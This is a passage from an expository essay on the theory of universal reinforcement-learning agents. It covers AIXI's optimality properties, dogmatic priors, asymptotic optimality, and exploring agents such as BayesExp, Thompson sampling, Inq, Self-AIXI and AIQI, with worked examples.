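With $\gamma = 0.5$ the same experiment is worth only 0.4, so AIXI pulls left. This gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, so the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2. The agent therefore faces the same decision at every step and pulls left forever. If the true environment is R, the agent predicts every percept perfectly and correctly calculates the value of its policy as 0.5, but the optimal value is 1.

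Hutter ran into this problem when he tried to derive optimal behaviour from the convergence of $\xi$. The derivation also requires the predictions to converge for actions that the agent considers and rejects, and he found that they are not guaranteed to. Leike describes this as the agent learning the value of its own actions but not of counterfactual ones.

### Best on average, and Pareto optimal

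The short-sighted agent isn't malfunctioning. Given its prior and its discount factor, pulling left really is the better bet. Before the first step, the value of any policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

AIXI maximises the left-hand side by definition, so no policy has a higher average, a property called Bayes-optimality. *From AGI to ASI* stresses that AIXI is optimal in precisely this sense, and that other agents may do better in particular environments. Hutter suggests regarding AIXI as "optimal by construction", as statisticians often do with slot machines of unknown pay-out rates, where they assume a prior over the rates and maximise expected winnings. That seems fair, but the guarantee is then only as good as the weights.

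In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved two theorems about agents of this kind. The theorems hold for a mixture over any countable class of environments, with any positive weights. AIXI is the case where the class and the weights are universal.

The policy that maximises value in the mixture is provably Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. A policy that did so would have a higher weighted average value, because every weight is positive, but the mixture's optimal policy already has the highest possible average.

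Hutter also bounds how much more than AIXI another policy can get in some environments by getting less in others. If the policy does worse than AIXI in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most its loss times the weight of the first environment divided by the weight of the second. With the original levers and $\gamma = 0.9$, AIXI gets 1 in L and 0.9 in R. L has four times the weight of R, so a policy that gets 0.1 less than AIXI in L can get at most 0.4 more in R. The policy that pulls right first gets 0.1 less in L and only 0.1 more in R.

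Pareto optimality is a weak property, though. Leike later proved that every policy, even one that acts at random, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy, some environment in that class rewards exactly the actions that policy takes and punishes the alternatives.

### Self-optimizing where any policy can be

Hutter's other theorem is about the value the agent gets in its actual environment. In the simplest version, an agent lives for $m$ steps, and a policy is self-optimizing if, in every environment of the class, its average reward per step approaches the best possible average as $m$ grows.

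Some classes of environments make this impossible. Hutter's example has two environments in which the first action sends the agent either to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every later step, or to hell, with a reward of 0. The two environments differ in which action leads where. Any first action leads to hell in one of them, so AIXI's failure there is not a flaw specific to AIXI.

The theorem says that this is the only kind of excuse. If some policy is self-optimizing for a class, then the optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too. Let $\Delta_\nu$ be the amount by which the known self-optimizing policy falls short of the optimum in environment $\nu$. The mixture's optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ has the highest average value, so its average shortfall is no larger than $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\Delta_\nu$. Shortfalls are never negative, so the part of that average due to the true environment $\mu$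 cannot be larger than the whole:

$$V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu \le \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu$$

If every per-step shortfall on the right tends to zero, so does the one on the left. But the factor $1/w(\mu)$ can be very large. If the known policy is within 0.01 of optimal in every environment, the mixture's policy is within 0.05 of optimal in an environment of weight 0.2. In an environment of weight $2^{-20}$, the bound is over 10,000, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The known policy would have to be within about a millionth of optimal for the bound to be useful there.

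A second version of the theorem counts discounted reward from the present step onwards and allows any past actions, including those of a different policy. This version uses the updated weights, so the factor in front would grow without bound if the weight of the true environment approached zero. Hutter rules this out by showing that the ratio of the prior weight of $\mu$ to its current weight never rises on average when $\mu$ is the true environment. By a standard martingale theorem, a non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite value with probability one.

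Hutter applied both versions to finite Markov decision processes in which some policy visits every state again and again. One self-optimizing policy for these processes acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best plan for those estimates. If it runs for a million steps, 10,000 of them, or 1%, are random, and the errors in its estimates are also on the order of 1%. The theorem then shows that the optimal policy for a mixture over such processes is also self-optimizing, and this policy doesn't require anyone to choose the length of a random phase.

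The discounted version also requires the effective horizon to grow without limit. It does so if the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, but not under ordinary geometric discounting. In the example with the lever that always gives a reward of 0.5, suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and the agent has pulled left many times. It must now pull left to be optimal in L and right to be optimal in R, so no policy can be close to optimal in both. An agent whose horizon keeps growing can pull right once to learn which environment it is in, losing almost none of its future discounted reward. But if pulling right in L also broke both levers permanently, even an unlimited horizon wouldn't help.

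The class of all computable environments contains traps like that one, so it has no self-optimizing policy. The theorem therefore covers agents that use AIXI's method on classes that do have one, but not AIXI itself with its full universal prior. Some later summaries are less precise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, lists self-optimization among AIXI's properties, though it adds that a bad choice of prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

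### A measure of intelligence that AIXI maximises

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same mathematics into a definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and summed them up as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave every policy a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

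The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which removes the need for a discount factor. The value $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ measures how well the agent $\pi$ achieves the goal defined by the rewards of the environment $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. Deep Blue, the chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that keeps a table of the average reward after each pair of observation and action, and usually takes the action with the highest average.

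Apart from discounting, this sum is the average that AIXI maximises. If the two lever environments (in their original form) were the only ones, AIXI would score 0.98, an agent that always pulled left would score 0.8, and one that tossed a coin at each step would score 0.5. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to mirror AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. The score also depends on the prior as much as AIXI does.

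More important for the question of models, the measure places no limits on how an agent works inside. Only its policy counts.

### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

The same is true of the optimality theorems. Their proofs use the fact that AIXI's policy has the highest value in the mixture, and don't depend on how the agent arrives at its actions. If an agent looked up its actions in an infinite table that listed AIXI's action for every possible history, it would be Bayes-optimal and Pareto optimal and have the maximum intelligence score, even though it had no component that predicts percepts.

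A finite table is enough to score close to the maximum on the intelligence measure. Leike points out that a policy can do well by memorising what AIXI would do for the first $k$ steps, if $k$ is large enough for discounting to make the later rewards negligible. This isn't a practical way to build an agent, since somebody would first have to work out AIXI's actions, presumably with a model. But the table's existence means we can conclude from the theorems only that a universal model with planning is *sufficient* for these kinds of optimality. None of the proofs shows that an agent *needs* one.

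Until 2026, as Kim and Lee observe, every agent that anyone had proved optimal in this general setting had an explicit model of its environment, and researchers had repeatedly listed the model-free case as an open problem. This seemed to suggest that a model is indispensable, but it could also have been because a model makes the proofs easier. Predicting percepts means matching $\mu$, which stays the same whatever the agent does. Predicting the agent's own return is harder because the correct answer changes whenever the agent changes its policy.

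## Why can AIXI fail to become optimal, and which agents do better?

How good a universal model becomes depends on the evidence the agent collects. In the previous section, an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ pulled the left lever for ever because it was too short-sighted to try the right one. A more patient AIXI may also explore too little. Hutter conjectured that AIXI's average shortfall over its lifetime would tend to zero in every computable environment, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. But Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal, and extended the result to any other fixed prior.

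### When exploring no longer looks worthwhile

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to $i = 0$, 1/12 to $i = 1$, 1/24 to $i = 2$ and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, testing the second action once at step 0 is worth

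$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

Never testing it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores at first. But suppose that it tests the second action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every switch up to step 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Any further test is then worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests the action again. (The same calculation gives less than 0.5 after a failed test at any step from 9 onwards.) If the switch happens at step 1,000, the agent goes on collecting 0.5 for ever when it could be getting 1.

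That agent had a special prior, but every version of AIXI has some environment where this happens. In Leike's version of Orseau's proof, one action pays 0.5, and the other starts a detour that pays nothing for so long that almost no discounted reward is left afterwards. The detours get longer as the agent ages, so if AIXI kept taking them, the value of its policy at the start of each detour would tend to zero. AIXI's estimate of that value converges to the true value, so it would tend to zero too. But the true environment is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w$. The other action earns 0.5 there, so AIXI's estimate for the best policy, which is the one it follows, can't fall below $w/2$. This contradiction means that AIXI takes only finitely many detours.

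A second environment could be identical until AIXI has stopped exploring, and afterwards give a reward of 1 for the action AIXI has abandoned. AIXI behaves the same way in both, so it stays 0.5 below the optimum forever in the second. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". In a later version of the work, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), he maintained that AIXI's behaviour is still the most rational. That is a fair description of an agent that trusts its prior, which raises the question of how bad a universal prior can be.

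### Dogmatic priors

It can be very bad, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Suppose that an agent's current policy earns 0.5 a step. Its prior gives a credence of 0.9 that any deviation brings a reward of 0 for ever, and 0.1 that it brings a reward of 1 for ever. Deviating is worth

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$$

so the agent carries on as before. As with the short-sighted agent at the levers, carrying on never changes the weights, so the agent never tests the belief. Here, though, patience doesn't help, because the punishment it fears is permanent and deviating is worth 0.1 whatever the discount factor.

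The same trick works for AIXI and any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. Start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first deviation. Combine $\nu$ and $\xi$ in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. The combination still gives every computable environment some weight, so it comes from a universal prior. But deviating from $\pi$ is worth at most

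$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

because only the $\xi$ part offers any reward for it. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as $\xi$ predicts a return above $\varepsilon$ from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, since fear of hell keeps the agent faithful to an arbitrary doctrine.

With such a prior, AIXI can keep playing any one slot machine forever, provided the machine's average reward is above zero. In a game where it gets a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception, because the threat of losing all later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

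A small change to the universal computer can produce such a prior, though Leike and Hutter call the resulting computers unnatural. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the computer with the dogmatic prior can run any program written for the original computer once a 7-bit prefix is added. In pure prediction of a deterministic sequence of bits, those 7 extra bits raise the limit on the number of wrong predictions by only 7, but they can determine what AIXI does for the rest of its life. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal computer. One attempt weighted computers by how easily they simulate one another, but it failed because no stable set of weights exists.

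This shows that a universal prior can still make AIXI dogmatic, so any claim that AIXI performs well needs an argument about its particular prior. I don't think it shows that a sensible prior would make AIXI dogmatic.

### What is left of AIXI's other guarantees

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that every policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in some, the two would have to choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that replays this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Pareto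 optimality therefore cannot distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

The Legg-Hutter intelligence score distinguishes between policies, but the ranking depends on the choice of universal computer. Some universal computers put 99.9% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. AIXI, still planning with its old prior, then scores less than 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores more than 0.999. Any computable policy, including Deep Blue's and the policy of doing nothing, scores as close as we like to the maximum on some universal computer.

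That leaves Bayes-optimality, which means little to anyone who doesn't share AIXI's prior. Leike therefore calls AIXI a relative theory of intelligence and looks for a standard of optimality that doesn't depend on a prior.

### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

His candidate is asymptotic optimality. Let $G_t$ be the gap $V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ in the true environment $\mu$ at step $t$. Definitions of asymptotic optimality differ in how this gap must shrink. Kim and Lee's guarantee is the strong kind, except that it allows a gap of $\varepsilon$ to remain.

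| Kind | What must tend to zero, in every environment of the class |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | $G_t$ itself, with probability one |
| In mean | The expected value of $G_t$ |
| Weak | The average of $G_1,\dots,G_t$, with probability one |

Simple patterns of mistakes show how weak optimality, optimality in mean and strong optimality differ. In these examples, the gap is 1 when the agent errs and 0 otherwise. An agent that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has made 11 mistakes by step 1,024, so its average gap is about 0.01 and still falling. It is weakly optimal, but not optimal in mean, because it is certain to err again at every later power of 2. An agent that errs at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently each time, is optimal in mean. It isn't strongly optimal, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the mistakes never stop.

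Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose an agent's life consists of blocks, each twice as long as the last, and it errs throughout block $k$ with probability $1/k$. Its expected gap tends to zero. But bad blocks keep occurring, and by the end of each one the agent has spent at least half its life making mistakes, so it isn't weakly optimal.

### Why a predictable agent cannot be strongly optimal

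Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments, if the discount function is computable. The proof applies to any deterministic agent, with or without a model.

Suppose that "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" always pays 0, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Three downs in a row cost the agent at least 0.1355 in value when it begins them:

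$$0.5 - 0.9^3 \times 0.5 = 0.1355$$

A strongly optimal agent can make such a mistake only finitely many times, so after some step $T$ it never plays down three times in a row.

Suppose the environment changes after step $T$ so that, once the agent has played down three times in a row, every later down earns a reward of 1. The agent never plays that sequence, so it sees the same percepts as before and keeps earning at most 0.5. The optimal policy would take three rewards of 0 and then 1 at every later step, which is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The gap is at least 0.229 at every step after $T$, so the agent isn't strongly optimal after all.

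An agent that randomises can escape this argument. Suppose it plays down with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, deciding afresh each time. At step 1,000 this probability is 0.1, and the chance of three downs in a row is about 0.001, or $1/t$. The loss from exploring tends to zero because each down becomes unlikely, but the triple downs never stop, for the same reason that the mistakes with probability $1/t$ never stopped. Deciding afresh matters because an agent that committed to all three downs after the first would face a substantial gap every time it began.

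Under geometric discounting, some deterministic agents are weakly optimal, but no computable ones are. If a program can predict the agent's actions, a computable environment can run that program and give a reward of 1 for every action except the predicted one. Under some other discount functions, even incomputable deterministic agents cannot be weakly optimal. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$, so an exploration long enough to be informative takes up a constant fraction of the agent's time. This growing horizon is a disadvantage when there is always more to explore, although it helped AIXI's method in finite Markov decision processes, where a fixed number of steps is enough to explore everything.

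### Exploring for information

An agent that does better than AIXI must therefore keep exploring forever, and for long enough each time. Random experiments that become rarer aren't enough in general. Suppose an action does something useful only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An agent that experiments with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will experiment at an average of only two of those steps over its lifetime ($1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 2$), and may never learn what the action does.

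BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, explores when it expects to learn something. To measure learning, it compares the weights of the environments before and after a stretch of experience $h'$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid hh')\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

This is the information gain, in bits. In the dogmatic example, deviating reveals the reward. The agent gains 3.32 bits if the reward is 1 (credence 0.1) and 0.15 bits if it is 0 (credence 0.9), an average of 0.47 bits.

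BayesExp normally acts like AIXI. As Aslanides describes, it also computes the most information it could gain by exploring up to its horizon. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it ignores reward and follows the most informative policy for a full effective horizon. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), knowledge-seeking agents differ from AIXI only in their utility functions, so this exploring policy is AIXI with a different goal. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent in the dogmatic example will deviate once the threshold drops below 0.47.

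The bursts become rarer because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. With a threshold of $\varepsilon$, there are at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ bursts, each lasting a horizon of $H$ steps, so exploration takes at most on the order of $H/\varepsilon$ steps. BayesExp is weakly optimal in every computable environment, including stochastic ones, if $H/\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than the agent's age and the horizon never shrinks. Under geometric discounting, any threshold that falls slowly enough meets these conditions. BayesExp isn't strongly optimal, because every burst gives up reward for a whole horizon.

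### Acting on a guess

Thompson sampling explores without calculating the value of information. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for problems like choosing among slot machines, and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any countable class of environments. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one before drawing again.

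In the dogmatic example, the agent draws the optimistic hypothesis with probability 0.1 each time and deviates when it does. The chance that it still hasn't deviated is 0.35 after 10 draws and less than 0.00003 after 100. More generally, if the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it follows the plan for that environment, gets less than predicted, and lowers that environment's weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may keep some weight while the agent acts on it, but the true environment keeps some too. When the agent draws the true environment, it gets more reward than the pessimistic one predicted.

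Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, with no condition on how the horizon grows. It isn't strongly optimal, and their counterexample turns on the same kind of commitment as the triple downs. Staying put pays 0.5 a step. A two-step detour may lead to something better, but only from some unknown date onwards, and in the true environment that date never comes. The agent must keep checking. After the first step of a detour, the best course would be to turn back, but the agent follows its chosen plan to the end. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this costs at least 0.045 in value each time, and it happens infinitely often. They left open whether the agent is weakly optimal. (Some later papers describe it as weakly optimal anyway.)

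Thompson sampling can also have a poor expected return under its own prior. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99. Of 100 others, one always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a Bayes-optimal agent always plays the machine that pays 0.99. Thompson sampling tries about fifty of the others on average before it finds the good one, which pays only 0.01 more.

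### Inq

Neither BayesExp nor Thompson sampling is strongly optimal, and in 2016 nobody knew whether any agent could be. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves that an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly optimal.

At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$. An expedition is the most informative plan for $m$ steps, and it may start now or have started up to $m-1$ steps ago. Inq takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

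$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The first term keeps the total probability from exceeding 1: it allows at most 1/2 for the expedition of one step, 1/12 for each of the two possible starting times of a two-step expedition, and 1/36 for each of the three starting times of a three-step one.

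Inq makes a new random decision at every step, so it can abandon an expedition halfway. Completing three steps of exploration may require an event with probability at most 1/36 to happen three times in a row, a chance of at most about one in 47,000. Many expeditions therefore go unfinished, but the agent avoids being locked into long plans that lose reward, the problem that kept Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal.

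Inq can gain only a finite amount of information in total, so its probability of exploring tends to zero with probability one. That probability depends on how informative the best expedition is, so even the best expedition must eventually teach Inq almost nothing. No other course of action over the same number of steps is more informative, so $\xi$ predicts the consequences of all of them correctly. AIXI has this guarantee only for the actions it takes. Because the predictions are also right for the actions Inq rejects, the plan that is best in $\xi$ is nearly the best in the true environment, and Inq follows it almost all the time.

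Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, with or without chance, as long as its horizon doesn't grow without limit, a condition that geometric discounting satisfies. Cohen and colleagues suspect but haven't proved that no agent with an unlimited horizon could achieve the same. Inq is incomputable, as any strongly asymptotically optimal agent for this class of environments must be.

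They also tested a simplified version of Inq in small grid worlds where a single cell gave a reward three-quarters of the time. In a 10 by 10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. In a 20 by 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling often sampled an environment in which the reward was beyond its planning range of six steps, and then moved at random. These results are only weak evidence about the general case, because the tests used tractable approximations and an easy kind of exploration, where all that matters is visiting new cells.

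All three agents keep an explicit model. BayesExp and Inq plan using the mixture $\xi$, and Thompson sampling plans using one environment at a time. Curiosity in BayesExp and Inq also depends on the model, because they define information as a change in the weights of competing environments. An agent without an explicit model would need some other reason to explore.

### The price of trying everything

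In the dogmatic example, all three agents eventually deviate from the safe policy. If the pessimistic hypothesis is true, they never receive any reward again, though they count as optimal from then on.

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that this danger is general. Their No Heaven assumption is that the true environment doesn't let the agent's value approach the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, if a program can recognise a kind of situation and that kind keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent will carry out every computable plan of finite length in that situation infinitely often.

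To see why, suppose the agent stopped after trying the plan 1,000 times. Some computable environment is identical to the true one up to that point, but gives the maximum reward forever once the plan is tried a 1,001st time. The agent would never discover this, so it would not be optimal in that environment.

Suppose that a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 0.7%, and the chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. The theorem is that, with probability one, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, for any fixed probability, the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunities left to bring it about with at least that probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to do so. Cohen and colleagues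 call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world could always find a way to destroy itself. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, but it concerns opportunities that make up a lasting fraction of their lives. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all explore enough to be in danger even without the No Heaven assumption.

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

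Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Leike and colleagues make a related assumption, that the environment is recoverable. This means that even an agent that has followed the worst policy so far can switch to the optimal one and lose less and less from the delay as time goes on. In such an environment, with a suitable discount function, Thompson sampling's average loss of reward per step tends to zero, compared with following the best policy for that environment from the start. No agent can have such a guarantee in an environment with traps it cannot escape.

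AIXI can fail to become optimal because it stops exploring when the risk no longer seems worth taking. Cohen and colleagues think that is reasonable. Whether it is depends on the prior, because the same caution that keeps AIXI away from a real cliff also keeps it playing a bad slot machine.

Their proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot. It hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor's actions. If its horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, because Mentee may never discover a better strategy that the mentor never tries. Mentee is also only as safe as the mentor's choices.

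### What the guarantees mean for a finite life

Asymptotic guarantees set no deadline, so an agent could act at random for its first trillion steps, then switch to Inq, and still be strongly optimal. Leike notes that this is odd, because a discounting agent cares most about the near future, while the guarantee covers only the distant future.

No single deadline can hold for every environment in the class. Imagine a lock with a code of 40 binary digits, which gives no reward until the agent enters the right code and a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. An agent that knew the code could open the lock in 40 steps, which gives a value of 0.67 with $\gamma = 0.99$. There are about a trillion codes, so an agent with time for a million attempts has about one chance in a million of opening a lock with a randomly chosen code. For any longer deadline, a longer code makes success just as unlikely.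 Inq will eventually open every such lock, but the time it needs depends on the lock, and it can't know in advance how long that will be.

A guarantee for a finite life therefore has to be weaker in some way. It can cover a smaller class of environments, as when Strehl and colleagues proved a bound on the number of bad steps in finite Markov decision processes. Or it can cover the whole class if it guarantees just Bayes-optimality, which holds from the first step but only on average over the agent's prior.

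## Can a universal agent be nearly optimal without a model of its environment?

AIXI, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all plan using an explicit model of the environment. Self-AIXI, from 2023, still uses a model but doesn't plan, and AIQI, from 2026, works without planning or a model of the environment.

### Self-AIXI keeps the model and drops the planning

To evaluate an action, AIXI searches through all its possible later choices. Self-AIXI predicts its later choices instead. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), gave it two mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture environment $\xi$, which predicts percepts. The other, written $\zeta$, is a weighted average of policies and predicts the agent's own actions. Bayes' rule updates both in the same way, so a policy gains weight in $\zeta$ if it gave a high probability to the action that the agent really took. The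 agent's choice is then

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

This is the action with the highest expected return if $\xi$ generates the percepts and $\zeta$ generates all later actions. The formula has one maximisation, whereas AIXI's has one for every future step.

The agent's choices improve over time, even though this method looks too short-sighted to work. The action with the highest value is at least as good as the average of the actions $\zeta$ predicted. After the agent takes that action, $\zeta$ gives it more probability in similar situations, so the next values are calculated for a slightly better policy. Game-playing programs such as MuZero similarly train a network to predict the moves that their search will choose. Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of why this works, and they argued that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's.

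Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objected to two assumptions in their proof. The first is that the class of policies in $\zeta$ includes Self-AIXI's own policy. They gave no class that does, though Wyeth thought this was easy to fix. He was harsher about the second, a condition called "sensible off-policy", which he found inscrutable and said "essentially assumes the conclusion".

His example is an agent that can swim from its island to a better one, but could also choose to sink once it is in the water. Suppose staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Jumping in gives 0 for one step, after which swimming gives 1 per step for ever and sinking gives 0 for ever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, jumping and then swimming has a value of 0.9, so AIXI jumps. But suppose $\zeta$ assigns only a 50% probability to the agent swimming once it is in the water. Self-AIXI then values the jump at $0.9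 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, which is less than the 0.5 from staying, so it stays on land. It never leaves, because it can't learn on land how it would act in the water. If it fell in, it would swim, because it would value swimming at 1 and sinking at 0.

The disputed condition compares how far the predicted policy falls short of the optimum after different actions. Roughly, the shortfall after the worst next action must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the shortfall after the agent's own action, and $1/\gamma$ is 1.11 here. The shortfall is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ on land and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ in the water, which is 1.25 times as much, so the condition fails. If we replace 50% by any other probability $q$, the condition fails exactly when $q$ is below 0.556, which is also exactly when the agent makes the mistake of staying on land. In this example, at least, Wyeth's complaint is right, because the condition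 excludes only the cases in which the agent goes wrong, and all of them.

Wyeth tried to replace it with an assumption of self-trust, meaning that the agent is almost certain it will keep choosing actions in the same way. He later marked his theorem as broken, because the agent can still undervalue actions it doesn't take.

Kim and Lee repaired the proof by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI acts as before, except that at each step it picks a random action with a small probability $\tau$. An agent that meets many such crossings will sometimes jump in at random and nearly always see itself swim, after which $\zeta$ predicts swimming. Kim and Lee prove that the modified agent is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal without the sensible off-policy condition. The random actions never stop, so the agent falls short of optimal by an amount that depends on $\tau$. The agent's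 own policy must still be in the class.

### AIQI predicts its return instead of its percepts

Self-AIXI uses its two mixtures only to calculate each action's expected return. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), drops both mixtures and predicts the expected return directly. The Q refers to action-values.

The full return is a sum over infinitely many rewards, which nobody can ever observe. AIQI therefore predicts the return over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$:

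$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M}$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$, $H = 3$ and the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 1, then $R_{t,3} = 0.1 \times (1 + 0.81) = 0.181$. With $M = 10$, this rounds down to $z_t = 0.1$. Because $z_t$ has only $M$ possible values, predicting it is like predicting the next letter of a text written in an alphabet of $M$ letters.

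An agent could learn to do this from a record of its past in which each action is followed by the return it led to. But the agent only finds out each return after a delay. With $H = 3$, the return for step 10 depends on the rewards at steps 10, 11 and 12, so an agent about to receive its percept at step 11 doesn't know it yet. The record would therefore always have gaps at the end, just before the return that the agent needs to predict.

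AIQI solves this by inserting a return only at every $N$-th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N = 5$, the record it uses at step 11 is

$$a_1 z_1 e_1\;\; a_2 e_2 \;\cdots\; a_5 e_5\;\; a_6 z_6 e_6\;\; a_7 e_7 \;\cdots\; a_{10} e_{10}\;\; a_{11}\;\, ?$$

The latest return in the record, $z_6$, depends on rewards up to step 8, which the agent has already received. At step 12 the agent needs a record with returns at steps 2 and 7, and at step 13 it needs one with returns at steps 3 and 8. AIQI therefore rotates through $N$ predictors, each of which receives every action and percept but only every $N$th return.

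Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture, as in AIXI, but of return-predictors instead of environments. A return-predictor $\phi$ is a rule that takes such a record, ending in an action, and gives a probability for each possible value of the return. When a return comes in, Bayes' rule updates the weights of the return-predictors, as it does for environments in AIXI. Suppose the mixture $\psi$ contains two return-predictors with equal weight. After a certain action, one gives probability 0.8 to a return of 0.9 and probability 0.2 to a return of 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. Their expected returns are 0.74 and 0.26, so the mixture's estimate is 0.5. If the agent takes the action and the return is 0.9, the weights change to 0.8 and 0.2. The estimate for that action in the same situation is then $0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26 = 0.644$.

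To act, AIQI calculates the expected return for each action,

$$\hat{Q}(h_{<t},a) = \sum_{z} z\,\psi(z \mid h_{<t}a)$$

and takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\tau$. With probability $\tau$ it picks an action uniformly at random. It needs these random actions because a return-predictor can learn what follows an action only if the agent sometimes takes it.

| Agent | What it predicts | How it chooses |
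| --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI | Percepts | Searches through all later actions |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | Compares values one step ahead |
| AIQI | Its own return | Compares values one step ahead |

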